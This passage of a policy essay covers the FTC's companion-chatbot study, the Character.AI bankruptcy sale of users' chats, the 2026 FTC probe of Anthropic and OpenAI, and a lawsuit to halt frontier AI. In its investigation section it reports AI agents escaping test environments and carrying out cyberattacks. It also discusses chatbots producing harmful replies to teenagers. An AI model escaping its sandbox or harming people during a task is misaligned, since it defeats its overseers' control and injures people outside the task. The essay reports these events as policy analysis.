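*FTC’s AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls the inquiry "urgently needed" but demands binding rules from Congress because "voluntary promises are not enough". One could object that a study postpones those rules. The FTC's social media study took nearly four years. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear around mid-2029, when a user who was 14 at the start of the inquiry would be 17 or 18.

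Holyoak answered that a study lets the Commission approach "its policy and enforcement work in an informed manner". A study also doesn't stop anyone else from acting, and Kentucky sued Character.AI about four months after the orders. The objection is therefore stronger against legislators who wait for the report than against the FTC for writing one. Later events support Public Citizen's point about voluntary promises. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned that Character.AI's recent limits on minors' access were voluntary and that a buyer of the bankrupt company could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

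Other critics worry about rules that go too far. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, legal time limits and bans for minors. She argues that these measures copy failed social media policies and cut children off from useful tools, but she accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective regulation. She favors better parental controls, safeguards for conversations about suicide, and an optional setting that lets a parent's device tell apps that the user is a child. Little of this conflicts with the FTC's study, which could help show whether families use the controls they already have.

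The FTC has been accused of overreach on children before. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board warned that the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller uses the episode to attack a different FTC proposal. Under that proposal, from July 2026, AI developers could be liable for steering their models' answers in ways users do not expect. He argues that the First Amendment protects this steering as a form of editing, much as it protects video game makers.

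The comparison with 1978 is a weak objection to a deception case. The FTC had proposed limits on a whole category of advertising, whereas a false claim that an app is safe is a specific misstatement. As Ferguson noted in the NGL case, the First Amendment does not protect fraud. The comparison is a stronger objection to an unfairness case over what a chatbot tells teenagers, particularly if the remedy restricted frank discussion of suicide or sex education as well as sexual role-play.

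A developer that uses the editing argument to claim a chatbot's replies as its own protected choices will also find it awkward to deny responsibility for them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* makes the related point that companies that can shape a chatbot's voice have trouble presenting themselves as mere conduits for other people's content.

### A defective product or an early warning

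Another objection is that treating chatbots as products may be too reassuring. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, told the Guardian in September 2025 that the Raine case exposed fundamental problems in controlling the technology, because ChatGPT's makers had not wanted it to behave that way (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). He saw the case as a warning about superintelligence, AI more capable than humans at every task, which he expects to end in catastrophe. If he is right, fixing one harmful kind of reply would leave the underlying problem in place.

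Three weeks earlier, in Psychiatric Times (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his coauthor Luciana Ramos had offered a more ordinary explanation that competes with Soares's, though they were not replying to him. They wrote that companies had excluded mental health professionals from training the chatbots, introduced no guardrails for the most vulnerable patients and failed to track the harm carefully. They also blamed a "fixation with promoting engagement and providing validation". On this view, companies got roughly the behavior they had trained for and failed to take precautions that would be basic in other industries.

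The Raine family's lawyers make a similar argument. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), their complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the release of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google, and that this decision "made proper safety testing impossible". It also alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations. If that is true, the company failed to use a safeguard it already had. That failure would explain why the conversations continued, but not why the model produced such replies, which is what concerns Soares.

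Differences between companies support the product explanation. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* describes tests in which only Snap's My AI and Anthropic's Claude typically refused to help researchers with harmful requests. If some developers can get their chatbots to refuse, the others could presumably do better, though the article cautions that the complexity of language models limits what technical safeguards can do. Meta's internal rules are even clearer evidence. People had written in them that romantic conversations with children were acceptable, so loss of control isn't needed to explain a chatbot that follows them.

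That evidence accounts for much of the harm, but it does not refute Soares, because a chatbot that typically refuses still sometimes complies. The best test would be what happened when companies tried hard to fix a problem. If the maker of the hypothetical app retrained its model and harmful replies fell from 30 in 1,000 test conversations to one, then stayed there through later versions, the problem would look like an ordinary, fixable defect. If harmful replies rose back to 20 with the next version, in kinds of conversation nobody had thought to test, that would support Soares's reading. The FTC asked for such records when it ordered companies to report the safeguards they had tested and the results.

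Consumer protection law can apply under either explanation, as long as the injured person is a consumer. It fits less well when a poorly controlled system harms someone who never used it. Ferguson (2024) told an international network of consumer protection agencies that deepfakes can injure people, though "not necessarily in their capacity as consumers", and warned against stretching the FTC's authority in order to regulate AI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that by October 2026, states suing OpenAI were complaining of "cyberhacking agents" as well as harm to children. By then, Ferguson's own agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under the FTC Act.

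## What followed, from October 2025 to December 2026

As of early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have published its report on companion chatbots. On August 22, the FTC's web page for the study, *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*, showed only the orders' title. The FTC also did not appear to have sued a companion chatbot company since issuing the orders. In the meantime, one of the seven companies in the study went bankrupt, and the FTC opened a law enforcement investigation of another.

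### A smaller Commission and an unfinished study

Holyoak, who had first proposed the study, left the FTC after the orders went out. Only two commissioners remained, Ferguson and Meador, and neither could bring a case over the other's objection. Ferguson's caution about enforcement therefore had more influence than in September 2025.

In February 2026 the FTC issued a policy statement on age verification under COPPA. To find out whether a user is under 13, a service may need a face scan or an identity document, but COPPA generally requires a parent's consent before the service collects a child's personal data. The FTC said it would not enforce that requirement against services that collected data solely to check age and met certain conditions. The statement doesn't require chatbot companies to check users' ages, but it removes one reason not to.

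Senators asked the FTC to go further by protecting older adults from chatbots and acting on AI toys. The 2025 orders covered both subjects only partly. Companies had to report usage for people aged 25 and over as a single group, so the data would not show older adults' use separately. The orders' definition of a companion included programs that run on a device, but no toymaker received an order.

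Ferguson gave his fullest account of the study in June 2026, when he told MLex that a 6(b) study usually takes about five years but that he expected to release this one "sometime next year". A report in 2027 would appear between 16 and 28 months after the orders, much faster than the social media study. He also said that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. The FTC had sent the orders nine months earlier with a 45-day deadline, so staff had probably agreed to let companies answer in stages.

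He hoped that the report would help Congress and state legislators, who were relying mostly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had already unanimously approved a bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots, though its members expected trouble getting it passed. By June, legislators in more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven states had laws on how chatbots interact with minors. The report will come too late to shape the first state laws. It also may not reveal much about how well they work, because most of each company's answers cover only the period up to the day it complied.

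Ferguson praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but did not want to follow him yet. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said. When the FTC did act, it would rely on its established powers over deception, unfairness and false advertising.

The agency's recent AI cases suggest what he had in mind. The FTC settled with Workado, which allegedly made false claims about how well its software could detect AI-written text, and finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised the "world's first robot lawyer". Both cases were about what a company said its product could do. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose customers had used its writing tool to produce fake reviews, because it thought the original complaint unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr decision would not prevent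 a case against a companion chatbot, since a chatbot that harms its own user is different from a tool that a customer misuses against other people. But it makes a case based on false safety claims seem more likely than one based on design alone.

Ferguson thought the study would help with such cases by showing what consumers expect from chatbots, so that the FTC could judge whether a company's statements were false. For example, a company's survey might show what parents understood "safe for teens" to mean. The FTC would probably have to demand the survey again before relying on it in a lawsuit, because of the limits on using 6(b) material directly.

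### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which let it keep running the app while it looked for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property.

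The company had already settled several lawsuits from families. The suit over the death of the 14-year-old in Florida ended that October with a settlement and dismissal, as Jones (2026) noted in an opinion article, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. No court will therefore decide in that case whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

The most contested asset was users' conversations with the chatbots. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. The records also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.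 The FTC had raised the possibility of such a sale when it opened its study, which included Character.AI, thirteen months before the company proposed this one.

Users had reason to think Character.AI would not sell their data. The states quoted a line from its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). In late October, the Justice Department's office for bankruptcy trustees told the court that a chatbot, when asked about privacy, had said it would share nothing without the user's "explicit permission". The office called the written policy "ambiguous" because other passages suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

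According to the same filing, the service had 12 million monthly users worldwide, down from more than 20 million in 2025, and they used it for an average of two hours a day. The bankruptcy thus made public the kind of figure the FTC had demanded, but the filing did not separate teenagers from adults.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened to ask for protections for children and consumers in any sale, as Nguyen (2026) announced for the Oregon Department of Justice in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*. At first, the company's draft sale contract included none of their nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

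On November 14 the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Hong found nothing in the agreement that required the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections or limited its use of the data. The company wanted to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

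On November 20 the coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, asked the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale, along with the AI models the company had trained on them. They cited earlier FTC cases to support excluding the models. In 2022 the FTC obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy data collected from children under 13 and any algorithms built with it. Another order required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built with users' biometric information. Jones explains that deleting the chats might not be enough because a model can retain personal information from its training data, and someone can sometimes extract it. Even if nobody could, the company would still profit from data it may have had no right to use.

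The company announced the result of the auction on December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bidder would get the brand, the apps and the AI models. Adult users' accounts and chat histories would also transfer so they could keep using the service, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not.

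Excluding those accounts meets one of the states' main demands and supersedes the November reports that minors' chats would go to the buyer. But as the announcement describes the deal, a 19-year-old who joined at 16 has an adult's account, so everything she wrote at 16 would transfer with it. The states' objection to selling any chats that users "created when they were minors" would cover those messages. A 15-year-old who registered with a false birthdate might also count as an adult. The company did not promise in its announcement to delete the minors' data it keeps, and the sale includes the models, along with anything they learned from children.

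State regulators still opposed the sale on December 3. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to close the sale around December 31. Judge Shannon could approve the sale, block the transfer of data or attach conditions. The US Trustee had appointed a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on November 18 to advise him.

The FTC does not appear to have taken part in the case, which is a little surprising because the dispute concerned a company in its study, a privacy promise and children's data. Other officials made the consumer protection arguments, relying partly on the FTC's past orders. The sale also makes the study harder to keep current, because the one recipient whose business centered on companion characters may have a new owner before the report appears.

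### The investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents, systems that perform tasks with little supervision, escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says a senior FTC official told ABC News that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts.

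On October 15, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, in a statement to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An anonymous source told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

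OpenAI is the only company known to be part of both inquiries, which differ in most other respects:

| | 2025 study | 2026 investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tool | 6(b) orders for written reports | Civil investigative demands for documents and testimony |
| Purpose | To understand an industry | To find out whether companies broke consumer protection law |
| Companies | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI and others not all publicly named |
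| Main concern | Chatbots' effects on children and teenagers | Safety incidents and other risks to consumers |
| Usual outcome | A public report | A complaint, a settlement or no action |

The FTC depends heavily on companies' accounts of themselves in the study, but in the investigation it also plans to seek information from outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It could then compare a company's description of an incident with the judgment of people outside the company.

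The investigation seems at odds with Ferguson's remark in June that he did not want to learn about the market through enforcement, but he was talking about chatbots. The FTC can also issue a subpoena and then close the investigation without suing or accusing anyone.

It is unclear whether consumer protection law fits the incidents. Suppose a company assures customers that its agents cannot reach the internet during safety tests, but an agent does and attacks the servers of a hospital that was never a customer. The FTC could argue that the assurance deceived customers if it mattered to their decision to buy. This may be why the FTC wants marketing materials as well as incident records.

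If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would need an unfairness claim. Patients whose records the agent exposed could not reasonably have avoided the injury, because they did not know about the test. But the FTC would also have to show that their injury was substantial, which would be difficult if the company had caught the agent within minutes. The company could also defend the test itself, because testing is how developers discover dangerous behavior. It would have a much weaker defense for running the test on a network it knew was insecure.

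A case of this kind could also make other companies less willing to disclose incidents themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, if disclosure mainly leads to subpoenas. The FTC could reduce that risk by bringing cases over false assurances and careless safeguards, rather than simply because an incident occurred.

The incidents support the view of chatbot harms as an early warning more than Meta's written rules did, because an agent that escapes its test environment does something its developer tried to prevent. Even so, a poorly built test environment would be an ordinary product failure. The documents the FTC has demanded could help distinguish the two, but the agency may never publish them.

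### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They relied on California's consumer laws against unfair business practices. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but California lets them sue under its own law, generally only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may struggle to meet that condition, since much of the harm they fear has not happened.

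The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, which help show that the companies knew of the danger and went ahead. The warnings would be less useful in a deception case, because a company that publicly calls its product potentially catastrophic is not hiding the risk. They also don't settle whether a court should stop the work. The leaders could argue that careful developers make the technology safer, and the court would have to weigh that claim against a danger whose probability nobody can measure well.

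The remedy the nonprofits want is also far broader than anything the FTC has sought over companion chatbots. They want a judge to stop companies from building models that no consumer has yet used. An order against a false safety claim changes what a company tells its customers, and an order to keep minors off an app changes who can use it.
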